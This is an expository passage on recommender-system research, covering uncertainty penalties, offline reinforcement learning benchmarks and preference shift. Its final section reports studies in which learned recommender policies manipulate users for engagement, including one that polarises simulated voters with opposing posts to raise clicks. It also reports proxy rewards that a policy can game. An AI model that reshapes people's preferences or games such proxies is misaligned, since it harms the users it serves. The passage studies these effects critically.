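Trying an uncertain item is useful only if the system can act on what it learns. Suppose item A has a known click rate of 0.30, while a new item's rate has a 70 per cent chance of being 0.20 and a 30 per cent chance of being 0.35. The new item's expected rate is 0.245, so A is the better choice for a single showing.

Now suppose that 200 showings are enough to tell which case is true. The trial loses 200 × 0.055 = 11 clicks on average. There is a 30 per cent chance that the item is good and brings 0.05 extra clicks at every later showing, so the average gain is 0.015 clicks per later showing. The trial makes up this loss after about 730 further showings. Over 10,000 showings, the net gain is about 140 clicks.

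In a live system, an item whose estimated reward is too high by chance gets shown more often, and the new data soon correct the estimate. A policy that learns only from an old log gets no new data, so if it picks a bad item because of such an estimate, it will keep showing that item until someone intervenes. Because uncertainty here adds risk without a chance to learn, a designer who distrusts the model has reason to subtract it from the estimated reward.

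Many companies fall between offline and live learning, because they train each policy offline on data collected by running the previous one. Jeunen and Goethals see no conflict between caution in offline learning and optimism in live learning, and call for research on combining them. Their experiments cover only one round of training, so they don't show how caution affects the data that later policies learn from.

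### Costs to new items and minority tastes

Over repeated rounds, a cautious policy can permanently exclude a new item. Suppose the new item in the table has a true click rate of 0.35, so it is better than A. Its lower bound would overtake A's after about 120 showings, but a policy that always picks the item with the highest lower bound will never show it, so its bound will never rise. A better prior can help, such as one based on how the creator's earlier items did, but that would favour established creators over newcomers.

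If 10,000 new items arrive in a day and optimism gives each one 120 trial showings, users will see 1.2 million recommendations chosen partly to gather data, and many of them will be poor. Creators could also exploit the optimism bonus by deleting an unsuccessful item and uploading it again as new.

Minority tastes raise a similar problem even for old items. Suppose the model estimates that a user from a small group of opera fans would click on an opera clip half the time, with an SD of 0.15 because the log has few people like her. The clip's lower bound is 0.254, below the 0.276 of popular item A, so the system recommends A. If both estimates are right on average, she loses two-fifths of her clicks. Jeunen and Goethals report average click rates, and Cief and colleagues average their errors over queries, so their overall gains could hide losses for such groups.

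Optimism helps these users only if the system tracks uncertainty about how each user, or group of similar users, responds to an item. If 10,000 randomly chosen people have seen an opera clip and 2 per cent clicked, the system can estimate its average click rate precisely. The bonus of 1/√*n* is only 0.01, even if the system has hardly ever shown the clip to opera fans. The first bonus in the recurrent exploration network works better here because it depends on each user's history, but it also promotes other unfamiliar items that the user may not want.

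A company can combine the two approaches by choosing most recommendations cautiously and reserving a few for trials. X's lift for posts with few views is a simple version of this. If a service makes a million recommendations a day and reserves 2 per cent for trials, it can show about 166 new items 120 times each per day. A service with thousands of new items a day would have to reserve more, accept shorter trials, or decide in advance which items deserve one.

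## Uncertainty penalties in training over long sequences

A shop that promotes one overrated item loses a few clicks, but errors can do far more damage when a policy plans a whole evening of recommendations, because its estimate for each step relies on its estimates for later steps. Researchers have tried to limit this damage by penalising uncertain predictions during training, before the policy recommends anything. Most of their tests score policies on recorded viewing times, clicks, purchases and ratings.

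### How small errors grow

In offline learning, an algorithm estimates the value of an action from the reward in the log plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_a Q(s',a)$$

The maximum in the Q-learning target is taken over the whole catalogue, but the log records outcomes for only a few items. *Value Penalized Q-Learning for Recommender Systems* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that predictions for items the log doesn't cover are unstable. The maximum picks out those that are too high, and the algorithm then trains on them as if they were evidence.

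Suppose every recommendation is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, so the true value of every action is 10. The catalogue has 10,000 items, and the estimated values have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 10,000 such errors is about 3.8 standard deviations above the average, or 0.38. After the first round of updates, the estimates are too high by 0.9 × 0.38, or about 0.35. The second round starts from these inflated estimates and adds new errors, which brings the excess to 0.66. If each round adds new errors of the same size, the excess levels off at about 3.5, so typical errors of 1 per cent inflate every value by 35 per cent. With γ = 0, the policy would still choose overrated items, but their errors would not spread to other estimates.

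Many researchers instead train the policy inside a world model, a learned simulation of the app that predicts how each user would respond to each item. This creates a similar problem. If the world model overrates gossip by 0.2 per item for some user, the policy can fill a 30-item session with gossip and collect 6 units of reward that the real user would not give. The predictions may also become part of the state, which is the policy's information about the user. *ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the state in DORL, a 2023 method, as a combination of the items a user has recently seen and the rewards the model predicted for them. A wrong prediction therefore distorts the next state as well as the current reward.

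### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

The usual remedy is to train the policy on a penalised reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here *r̂* is the predicted reward, *u* measures its uncertainty, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalised reward is the lower confidence bound from the previous section, applied at every simulated step. The policy learns to avoid whole sequences that contain items with uncertain rewards.

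Researchers often estimate *u* by training several models, from different random settings or on different samples of the log, and measuring how much they disagree. The models make similar predictions where the log has plenty of data to constrain them, but extrapolate differently where it doesn't.

Suppose five models predict the reward from showing a football clip and a pottery clip to the football viewer from the first section.

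| Clip | Five predictions | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Pottery | 0.20, 0.90, 0.40, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

Without a penalty, pottery has the higher reward. With *λ* = 1, the penalised reward is 0.49 for football and 0.31 for pottery. Football has the higher penalised reward whenever *λ* is above about 0.35.

Agreement between models is only indirect evidence of accuracy. All five learn from the same log and usually have the same structure, so they may make the same mistake, and the estimated uncertainty will then be too low. They also predict the same proxy reward, so their disagreement doesn't measure how far that proxy is from the intended goal.

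DORL instead trains each of its models to predict a variance as well as an average reward, and uses the largest predicted variance as the uncertainty penalty. This variance can include feedback noise, so the penalty may steer the policy away from items merely because responses to them vary, the mistake described in the previous section.

Penalties add up over a sequence, as errors do. Suppose a run of unfamiliar documentaries is worth 0.6 per step with a penalty of 0.15, and a run of familiar clips is worth 0.5 with a penalty of 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the true long-run values are 6 for the documentaries and 5 for the clips, but the penalties reduce them to 4.5 and 4.9, so the policy will choose the clips even though the documentaries are better.

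### Shrinking uncertain values instead

Gao and colleagues apply the penalty to the estimated value of the next action instead of to the reward. Their method, Value Penalized Q-learning, trains several value functions and multiplies each value by a weight that falls as they disagree:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_a\frac{Q(s',a)}{1+\lambda\,\sigma(s',a)}$$

The standard deviation across the value functions is *σ*. They argue that subtracting *λσ* works badly with large catalogues. With 10,000 items, *λ* must be nearly 4 to cancel the 3.8 standard deviations that taking the maximum adds. An item with a value of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would then score about −0.1, although their rewards are never negative (a purchase earns 1 and a click 0.2). They warn that negative values can destabilise training. Multiplication with their preferred *λ* of 20 gives the same item a score of 0.3/3 = 0.1.

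The weight has the same effect as a lower discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and the weight is 0.5, the effective discount factor is 0.495. A policy trained this way becomes short-sighted only where the models disagree. If *λ* is too large, the policy learns little beyond immediate rewards in any state.

Multiplying a negative reward by an uncertainty penalty makes a bad item look better. For example, multiplying −2 by 0.5 gives −1. Gao and colleagues suggest shifting all rewards upwards to prevent this. A designer using a formula like X's, in which a predicted report lowers a post's score, would need to make this shift.

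They tested the method on Retailrocket and Yoochoose, two datasets of clicks and purchases. Their final recommender is an ordinary model that predicts the user's next action. It uses the estimated values only during training, to give more weight to actions with a high estimated return, and not to rank items. The main measure is the hit rate, the share of actual clicks or purchases that appear among the model's top 20 suggestions.

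With SASRec, a widely used sequence model, the method raised the hit rate on Retailrocket from 63.9 to 71.7 per cent for purchases and from 35.2 to 37.9 per cent for clicks. The gains on Yoochoose were smaller, and the hit rate for clicks fell from 46.1 to 44.6 per cent when the base model was Caser.

Gao and colleagues also added up all their measures for each of three base models. Their method improved this total by 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. A version that subtracts a penalty improved it by an average of 4.0 per cent, the same as a method that combines several value functions without an explicit penalty. Subtracting uncertainty therefore had no measurable benefit in these tests, although multiplying by a weight did help.

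### Why the penalty favours popular items

The penalty barely affects popular items because they have the most data, so they can displace niche items even for users who love those items, like the opera fan in the previous section. Over a long session, a penalised policy may therefore keep recommending a few popular categories. Researchers call this concentration the Matthew effect.

*Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) introduced DORL to counter it. DORL keeps the uncertainty penalty and adds a term for variety:

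$$\tilde r=\hat r-\lambda_U P_U+\lambda_E P_E,\qquad P_E=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\text{uniform})$$

Here *P<sub>U</sub>* is the uncertainty penalty, and *π<sub>β</sub>* is the earlier policy that produced the log. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far that policy's choices were from an even spread. To calculate it, DORL takes a user's last few items as a pattern and counts which items followed that pattern in the log. If two items followed equally often, the divergence is 0 and DORL subtracts nothing from the reward. If one of them followed 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.37, and DORL subtracts *λ<sub>E</sub>* times that amount. The policy being trained therefore learns to prefer patterns that were followed by a variety of items in the log.

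The results in *DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) show the separate effects of the penalty and the variety term. The experiments use KuaiRec, a dataset from a short-video app. A simulated user watches up to 30 videos but quits early if a category repeats within four recommendations. MBPO and MOPO are general methods for learning in a world model, and MOPO adds an uncertainty penalty.

| Method | Reward per video | Videos per session | Dominance of popular categories |
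|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO: no penalty | 0.77 | 15.6 | 0.36 |
| MOPO: penalty | 0.89 | 12.8 | 0.48 |
| DORL: penalty and variety term | 0.77 | 26.7 | 0.38 |

MOPO chose videos with higher rewards than MBPO did, but its recommendations were more concentrated and its users quit sooner. Its total reward per session was slightly lower (11.4 against 12.0). Popular categories also dominated more under MOPO on a second video dataset, KuaiRand, but the difference was only about as large as the variation in each method's results.

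DORL raised the total to 20.5 entirely by making sessions longer, since its reward per video was no higher than MBPO's. The size of the gain depends on the simulator's rule for when a viewer quits. A real viewer may watch four cooking videos in a row, and a simulator that allowed this would reward variety much less.

### Correcting rewards with similar users

In *ROLeR*, Zhang and colleagues argue that neither caution nor variety can make up for inaccurate rewards. Their method, also called ROLeR, replaces the world model's predicted reward with the average feedback of the *k* most similar users, found by comparing viewing histories or the world model's learned user vectors. On KuaiRec, the corrected rewards were closer than DORL's to the true rewards, whether those were low or high.

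The average distance to those similar users, *d*, serves as the measure of uncertainty. The corrected reward *r̃* becomes

$$\tilde r\times(1-d)+\lambda_E P_E$$

Suppose a user's five nearest neighbours rated a jacket 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4, so the corrected reward is 4. If the average distance to those neighbours is 0.2, ROLeR lowers it to 3.2. For someone with unusual tastes and an average distance of 0.5, the same ratings would give only 2.

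In this formula, *d* depends on the user but not on the item, so it reduces all of one user's rewards by the same proportion and leaves her items in the same order unless the variety term changes it. If two neighbours have similar tastes but only one has seen a particular item, *d* does not reflect that difference. ROLeR lowers rewards more for unusual users, whereas the ensemble methods lower them more for unfamiliar combinations of user and item.

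ROLeR earned a total reward of 33.2 per session on KuaiRec, compared with DORL's 20.5. Sessions were about the same length, but the reward per video rose from 0.77 to 1.23. Zhang and colleagues also changed how the system encodes a user's history and initialises the item vectors. DORL earned 24.4 with those two changes, so the new rewards and penalty account for roughly 9 of the 13 extra points.

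### Updating rewards during training

DARLR keeps correcting its rewards while the policy trains, whereas ROLeR corrects them only once. In DARLR, a second learning agent, the selector, chooses a set of reference users at each recommendation. It earns a reward for choosing users who resemble the current user and for choosing users who differ from one another. The recommender then replaces its predicted reward with the average of the predictions for those reference users.

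The uncertainty penalty changes too:

$$P_U'=\frac{|\hat r_{\text{new}}-\hat r_{\text{old}}|}{\text{similarity}+\text{diversity}}$$

If an estimate rises from 3.0 to 3.6 and the reference users score 0.8 for similarity and 0.4 for diversity, the penalty is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 before weighting. If both scores were halved, the penalty would be 1. DARLR therefore penalises a sudden change more heavily when the reference users represent the user less well.

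An estimate can also settle on a wrong value. Once it stops changing, the penalty falls to zero, even if little data supports the estimate. This measure therefore tracks training progress more closely than estimation uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues compared all these methods on four datasets. The table shows the average total reward per session. UCB ranks items by an upper confidence bound, so it favours uncertain items. The last row shows a policy trained on the same rewards that the test uses, which gives a rough upper limit.

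| Method | KuaiRec | KuaiRand | Coat | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 3.6 | 1.7 | 73.7 | 66.8 |
| MBPO | 12.0 | 10.9 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| MOPO | 11.4 | 10.9 | 71.2 | 65.5 |
| DORL | 20.5 | 11.9 | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 13.5 | 76.2 | 68.4 |
| DARLR | 35.2 | 13.8 | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| Trained on the test reward | 36.7 | 14.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 |

DARLR comes first on every dataset, but its lead over ROLeR on KuaiRand and Yahoo is much smaller than the variation in each method's results. It also takes up to 10 hours of GPU time per trial to train, compared with 2 for ROLeR.

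The evidence for uncertainty penalties themselves is weak. MOPO differs from MBPO mainly in having an uncertainty penalty, and it does no better on KuaiRec, KuaiRand or Coat and only slightly better on Yahoo. UCB, which rewards uncertainty, beats DORL on Coat and Yahoo. The larger improvements came from the variety term on KuaiRec and from more accurate rewards on all four datasets.

In DARLR, the penalty seems to matter only in combination with the changing rewards. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the new penalty with ROLeR's fixed one, the total on KuaiRec fell from 35.2 to 32.9, and when they kept the new penalty but fixed the rewards, it fell to 32.5. Both versions did slightly worse than ROLeR.

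### Replacing noisy feedback with a learned average

Even when a log covers an item well, individual responses are noisy. If a user has a 3 per cent chance of buying a product, the reward is usually 0 and occasionally 1, with a standard deviation of 0.17, nearly six times the average reward of 0.03. An algorithm learning from such rewards needs many examples to detect that one product is slightly better than another.

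*Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Stabilization for Recommender Systems* (Cai, Bao and colleagues, 2023) replaces each recorded reward with a prediction of its average. A separate model learns from the log how likely each purchase was, and the policy trains on that probability, such as 0.03, instead of on zeros and an occasional one. If the predictions are right, the best policy stays the same and the algorithm finds it faster, but the policy learns any prediction error as though it were part of the reward. The method has no correction like the one in Takehi and colleagues' HyPeR, which uses recorded rewards to adjust the predictions.

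Cai and colleagues first measured how much noise harmed training in Virtual Taobao, a simulator of an online shop. Policies trained on simulated purchases learned more slowly and ended up worse than policies trained on the underlying purchase probabilities. They then tested their remedy by counting how many simulated sessions each method needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

| Base method | Raw feedback | Learned average |
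|---|---|---|
| DQN-att | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| DRR-att | 3.28 | 1.67 |
| URL | 9.43 | 4.87 |

Three simpler methods never reached that level with raw feedback, but did so with the learned average.

The researchers, most of whom work at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, also ran a two-week live test on coupon recommendations with more than 10 million people. Users of the new system returned to the coupon page 3.16 per cent more often and made 0.89 per cent more payments with coupons than a comparison group, whose recommendations came from a model that predicts only the immediate response. The new system both plans ahead and averages its rewards, while the comparison model does neither, so the test can't show how much the averaging contributed.

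### Learning more slowly from uncertain rewards

Another approach leaves uncertain rewards unchanged but reduces their effect on the policy. In *FlexRec* (Pan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the recommender is a language model that receives candidate items and a written request, such as to suggest new topics, and writes out a ranking. It produces a group of rankings for each request. Training makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage, which is a ranking's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

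Most of the scores are guesses, because users have responded to only a few of the candidates. A second model, the critic, predicts the missing rewards and a variance for each. FlexRec adds up the variances of the items in ranking *i* to get *v<sub>i</sub>*, and multiplies the ranking's advantage by the weight

$$c_i=\min\left(\frac{1/v_i}{\text{average of }1/v_j\text{ in the group}},\;1\right)$$

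The full formula also adds a tiny constant to each variance to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose three rankings have variances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16.

1. Their inverse variances are 100, 25 and 6.25, with an average of 43.75.
2. Dividing each by the average gives 2.29, 0.57 and 0.14.
3. Capping these at 1 gives weights of 1, 0.57 and 0.14.

If the third ranking has an advantage of 2, FlexRec's weight reduces it to about 0.29, so the ranking still becomes more likely, but only a little. A penalty on the reward would lower the ranking's score and might make it less likely. FlexRec's weight never reverses the direction of an update, so it doesn't push the model towards popular items as a penalty does, but it can still slow learning about niche items.

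Feedback noise also causes less trouble here than in a penalty. High variance may mean that the critic has little data or that users respond erratically, and both are good reasons to take a smaller step when learning from one guess.

However, the weights are relative, so if all three variances were 0.16, every weight would be 1, just as if they were all 0.01. FlexRec therefore takes full steps when the critic's estimates are equally uncertain for every ranking. Adding up the items' variances also assumes that their errors are unrelated. If the critic's estimates are too high for everything by one creator, a list full of that creator's videos is less reliable than *v<sub>i</sub>* indicates.

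Pan and colleagues report large gains from FlexRec on KuaiRec. Their main measure, NDCG@5, runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the best items are at the top of the first five. FlexRec scored 0.597, which is 59 per cent higher than the untrained language model (0.375) and 18 per cent higher than the best competing method (0.507), which fine-tunes the same language model on ideal rankings.

Much of FlexRec's gain probably comes from its other new component, which scores each item in a ranking separately. It calculates how much worse the list would become, on average, if the item swapped places with one further down. The evidence for the uncertainty weights comes from comparing training runs with and without them: the model trained without them improved quickly at first but then deteriorated. Pan and colleagues think the critic's errors had accumulated by then.

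### Punishing confident mistakes

*FlexRec* measures uncertainty about the reward, whereas *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's confidence in its own suggestions. Its model generates several candidate items, each with a probability. The item the user chose next earns a reward of 1. Every other candidate gets a penalty equal to its share of the probability the model gave to wrong candidates.

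Suppose the model gives three wrong candidates probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05. Their rewards are −0.75, −0.125 and −0.125. A simpler, uniform scheme would give all three the same reward, even though the model gave the first six times the probability of each of the others. Fan and colleagues report that training with uniform rewards often leaves a recommender worse than it was after supervised training, and that their method prevents this.

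A "wrong" item here is one that the user didn't choose next. She may never have seen it, and she might have liked it more than what she chose. The method penalises the model most for strongly recommending such an item. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that recommendation, unlike a factual question, has no single correct answer, but the reward still counts only the user's next choice as correct.

The method also gives more weight in training to hard cases, where the chosen item is low on the model's list or missing from it. This keeps easy predictions from dominating training. But an accidental tap is also hard to predict, so it gets a high weight too. An inverse-variance rule like FlexRec's would tend to reduce that weight, provided the critic classified the response as noisy.

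The model also learns to score its confidence in each recommendation, which a service could use to cut a list short when the remaining suggestions are doubtful. Fan and colleagues train this score to rank recommendations correctly rather than to match their actual success rates. A service could therefore use it to compare two suggestions, but not to estimate how likely the user is to accept either one.

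### What the benchmarks score

*DARLR* describes total reward as directly reflecting long-term user satisfaction. In *ROLeR*, Zhang and colleagues explain where the "true" rewards in these tests come from.

| Dataset | True reward | Source of the reward in the test |
|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | Viewing time, normalised | Recorded for 99.6% of user–video pairs |
| KuaiRand | Click | Model fitted to clicks on 0.6% of pairs |
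| Coat | Rating of a product | Model fitted to ratings of 5.3% of pairs |
| Yahoo | Rating of a song | Model fitted to ratings of 1% of pairs |

The true reward is an engagement signal on the two video datasets and a rating on the other two. In the notation of the first section, the tests measure how well a method reduces *r̂ − r̄*, the error in predicting the proxy. They don't measure *r̄ − v*, the gap between the proxy and user value. The 36.7 in the last row of the results table is therefore a rough ceiling for viewing time under the simulator's rules. A policy could reach it and still recommend videos that people regret watching. If an app normalises viewing time by a video's length, for instance, a ten-second clip that loops three times gets a higher reward than a ten-minute lesson watched once.

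Ratings are probably closer to user value than engagement is, since people give them deliberately. But a rating applies to a single item, so it can't show whether someone would want 30 such items in a row. Adding up 30 ratings assumes that the last item is as welcome as the first.

On KuaiRand, Coat and Yahoo, most of the rewards treated as true are predictions from DeepFM, the same type of model as the world model in which the policies train. If both models mispredict the reward for the same kind of item, a policy that repeats the error will score well.

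KuaiRec's test set records responses for nearly every pair of user and video, so researchers can score recommendations that the original app would never have made. KuaiRand's test clicks come from videos inserted at random into people's feeds, and the test ratings in Coat and Yahoo also cover randomly chosen items. This greatly reduces the selection bias of an ordinary log, but not proxy error.

The other tests have similar limits. Gao and colleagues count clicks and purchases, and Virtual Taobao counts simulated purchases. Pan and colleagues construct the correct answers for each request from existing data. For the request "explore new topics", an item scores highly if it matches the user's interests but belongs to a genre she hasn't watched recently. The test shows that the language model can follow the researchers' definition of exploration, which may not be the user's.

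Of these, only Cai and colleagues' live test observed real users over time. But returning to a page of coupons is still a proxy, since people may come back for the discounts whether or not the recommendations are good.

### Why reinforcement learning does well on short-term tests

These benchmarks also provide little evidence about long-term planning. In the simulators built from the four datasets, a user's response to an item is fixed in advance, regardless of what she saw before. The order of recommendations matters only because of the ban on repeats and the rule about categories. On Coat and Yahoo, all the methods in the results table reach the limit of 30 items, so the total reward is 30 times the average. The best policy there is to show each user her 30 highest-rated items in any order, which may be why UCB does so well without planning ahead.

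The tests on Retailrocket and Yoochoose are even more short-term, since they check only whether a model predicts the next click or purchase. It is odd that reinforcement learning helps on these tests, because a policy that plans ahead should sometimes accept a worse next step for better long-term results, which would lower its score.

Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte (2024) investigated this puzzle in *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation*. They found that adding a reinforcement learning objective to a next-item model makes it store more information about the items a user has already interacted with. They got similar gains by replacing that objective with a much simpler one, predicting how many items the user had interacted with. The benefit on these tests therefore seems to come from a better summary of the user's past.

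Gao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Ranking items purely by estimated long-term value performed worst of all the versions they tried. Training the value functions alongside the ordinary model improved it, even when they ignored the values. Using the values to weight the model's training improved it further, so the values carry some useful information, though perhaps only that purchases matter more than clicks.

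To show that planning ahead helps, researchers would need to test on users whose later responses depend on earlier recommendations. They would also need to compare the policy with a one-step recommender that has an equally good summary of each user's history.

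## Policies that change the users they learn from

The simulators in the previous section mostly fix each user's tastes in advance. Real tastes change, partly because of what a feed shows. Someone who sees chess videos for a month may start looking for more. A preference shift is a change that recommendations cause in a user's tastes or habits. A policy that plans several steps ahead can earn reward by causing such a shift.

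### Why planning ahead can favour changing the user

Suppose a user clicks on 50 per cent of the gardening posts she sees and 30 per cent of the celebrity gossip. One gossip post makes her curious, and from then on she clicks on 80 per cent of gossip. Gardening posts don't change her. Each click earns a reward of 1, and the system makes two recommendations.

- Gardening twice earns 0.5 + 0.5γ.
- Gossip twice earns 0.3 + 0.8γ.

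With a discount factor γ of 0.9, these come to 0.95 and 1.02, so the best policy starts with gossip, although she currently prefers gardening. With γ = 0, only the first click counts, so the best policy starts with gardening. Starting with gossip becomes better once γ exceeds 2/3. Its advantage grows in a longer session, because it loses 0.2 clicks at the first step and gains 0.3 at every later step.

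Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this for a user who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward after the user switches to the second set exceeds the best average without the switch, every optimal policy that plans far enough ahead causes the switch.

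A shift in a user's preferences can also increase the system's reward by making her easier to predict. If she wants either chess or gardening each evening and the system can't tell which, it guesses right half the time. If she came to want only gossip, it would always guess right, even if she enjoyed her evenings no more than before.

A policy can learn to change users' tastes without any concept of manipulation. If a gossip post gives a user a taste for gossip, temporal-difference learning credits the post with the later clicks that result. Training a policy to maximise only the next response gives no such credit, so it doesn't directly reward changing the user's tastes.

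A one-step policy can still change a user's tastes by accident, if the post they are most likely to click today also alters those tastes. It may also keep choosing clickbait, the problem that led YouTube to count later viewing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

### Short-sighted learners that act as if they planned ahead

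Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting γ to zero doesn't always produce a short-sighted policy. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes, for example by altering users' interests or driving some users away.

In the first, simple test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

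| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. An agent that maximises only the current reward should therefore defect. Cooperating is like showing the gossip post, since both lower the current reward and raise later reward.

Simple learners with γ = 0 almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. A copy that had been cooperating was receiving the benefits at the time of selection, so it was more likely to survive.

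Another algorithm, Q-learning, failed even without this selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last choice, so it was mostly comparing cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. A feed could go wrong in the same way if its policy has shown gossip for months. Its log would mostly record people who have already acquired a taste for it, and a one-step model that ignores their history would overestimate how much newcomers like gossip.

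Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. At each step a user arrives, the recommender picks a type of article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article increases the user's interest in similar ones, and users who dislike the top article become less likely to return.

Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when accuracy was below that. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so the result shows how much a training method increases them, not whether real readers change this way.

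One proposed remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner changed its users, another got the benefit. This worked well in simple tests but not on a simulated news site.

A/B testing resembles population-based training in one respect. Even if each version of a feed maximises only the next response, a company that keeps the version whose users are most active after several weeks may select one that has changed their habits. Each group of users stays with the same version throughout the test, so the version benefits from any habits it creates.

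### Polarising simulated users to earn more clicks

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use "user tampering" to describe a policy influencing users' opinions to increase engagement. Under their counterfactual test, a policy exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one a policy trained the same way would make in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

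In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Showing her a right-wing post makes her more likely to click on left-wing posts afterwards, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Likewise, showing left-wing posts to right-wing users makes them more likely to click on right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which seeing opposing views on social media made some people more polarised.

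This can increase total clicks if, for example, each right-wing post multiplies her chance of clicking on a left-wing post by 1.1. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts would get only 0.7 clicks but raise her chance to the limit, so the 23 left-wing posts that follow would get about 17, for a total of nearly 18.

The researchers trained a Q-learning recommender with γ = 0.999 on five kinds of user. With left-wing users it learned a strategy in three phases:

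1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although they got few clicks.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts to a user who was now more likely to click on them.

It did the opposite with right-wing users, and did not use a polarising strategy on centrists, who could not be polarised in the simulation. It used the same strategies on four kinds of user that were not in its training.

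A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It chose posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that tampering was not necessary for a good result. But about a third of the random posts come from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarises users as a side effect. Its reward is therefore a poor estimate of how much a policy could earn without any polarisation.

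The researchers deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. The experiment therefore confirms that polarising people increases the reward under these rules, and that an algorithm can learn to do it from clicks alone. It does not show whether the methods companies use would find such a strategy when there are millions of items and people's opinions also change for other reasons.

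### Predicting shifts and penalising them

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to use logged data to discover such a strategy before real users are exposed to it. They train a neural network on the lists that past users saw and the items they chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and a choice model, which is a formula the designers supply, converts those preferences into the probability of choosing each item. Engineers can then test a new policy on simulated users and see how the estimated preferences change.

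Carroll and colleagues judge which preference changes are acceptable without trying to define manipulation. They name a few preference paths that they trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat large departures from them as suspect. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the path her preferences would take if she saw random recommendations, which the researchers use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

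They measure a departure by asking how much the chosen items would be worth to the user if her preferences had followed the trusted path. The penalised reward for each step is

$$\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

Here *r̂*(*u*) is the value of the chosen item under preferences *u*, which can be her current ones (*u<sub>t</sub>*), her initial ones (*u*<sub>0</sub>), or those she would have after random recommendations (*u<sub>t</sub>*<sup>rnd</sup>). The weights ν<sub>1</sub> and ν<sub>2</sub> are both 1 in the experiments. Suppose gossip is worth 0.9 to her now but 0.2 under each of the other two sets of preferences, while gardening is worth 0.6 under all three. Gossip scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 and gardening scores 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, so the penalised policy chooses gardening.

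The researchers tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to find satisfying. They also made users' choices less random in some regions of taste, so a policy could earn more by shifting users' tastes towards those regions. The table gives the average total value of the items that users chose, judged by each set of preferences. The last column is the sum of the other three, apart from rounding.

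| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term policy got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. It moved most users' preferences into one small region. The one-step policy had no incentive to change preferences, but it still moved them in the same direction, though less strongly.

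With the penalty, the long-term policy kept users much closer to the trusted paths, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised policies' higher total is also less impressive than it looks, because they were trained to maximise it.

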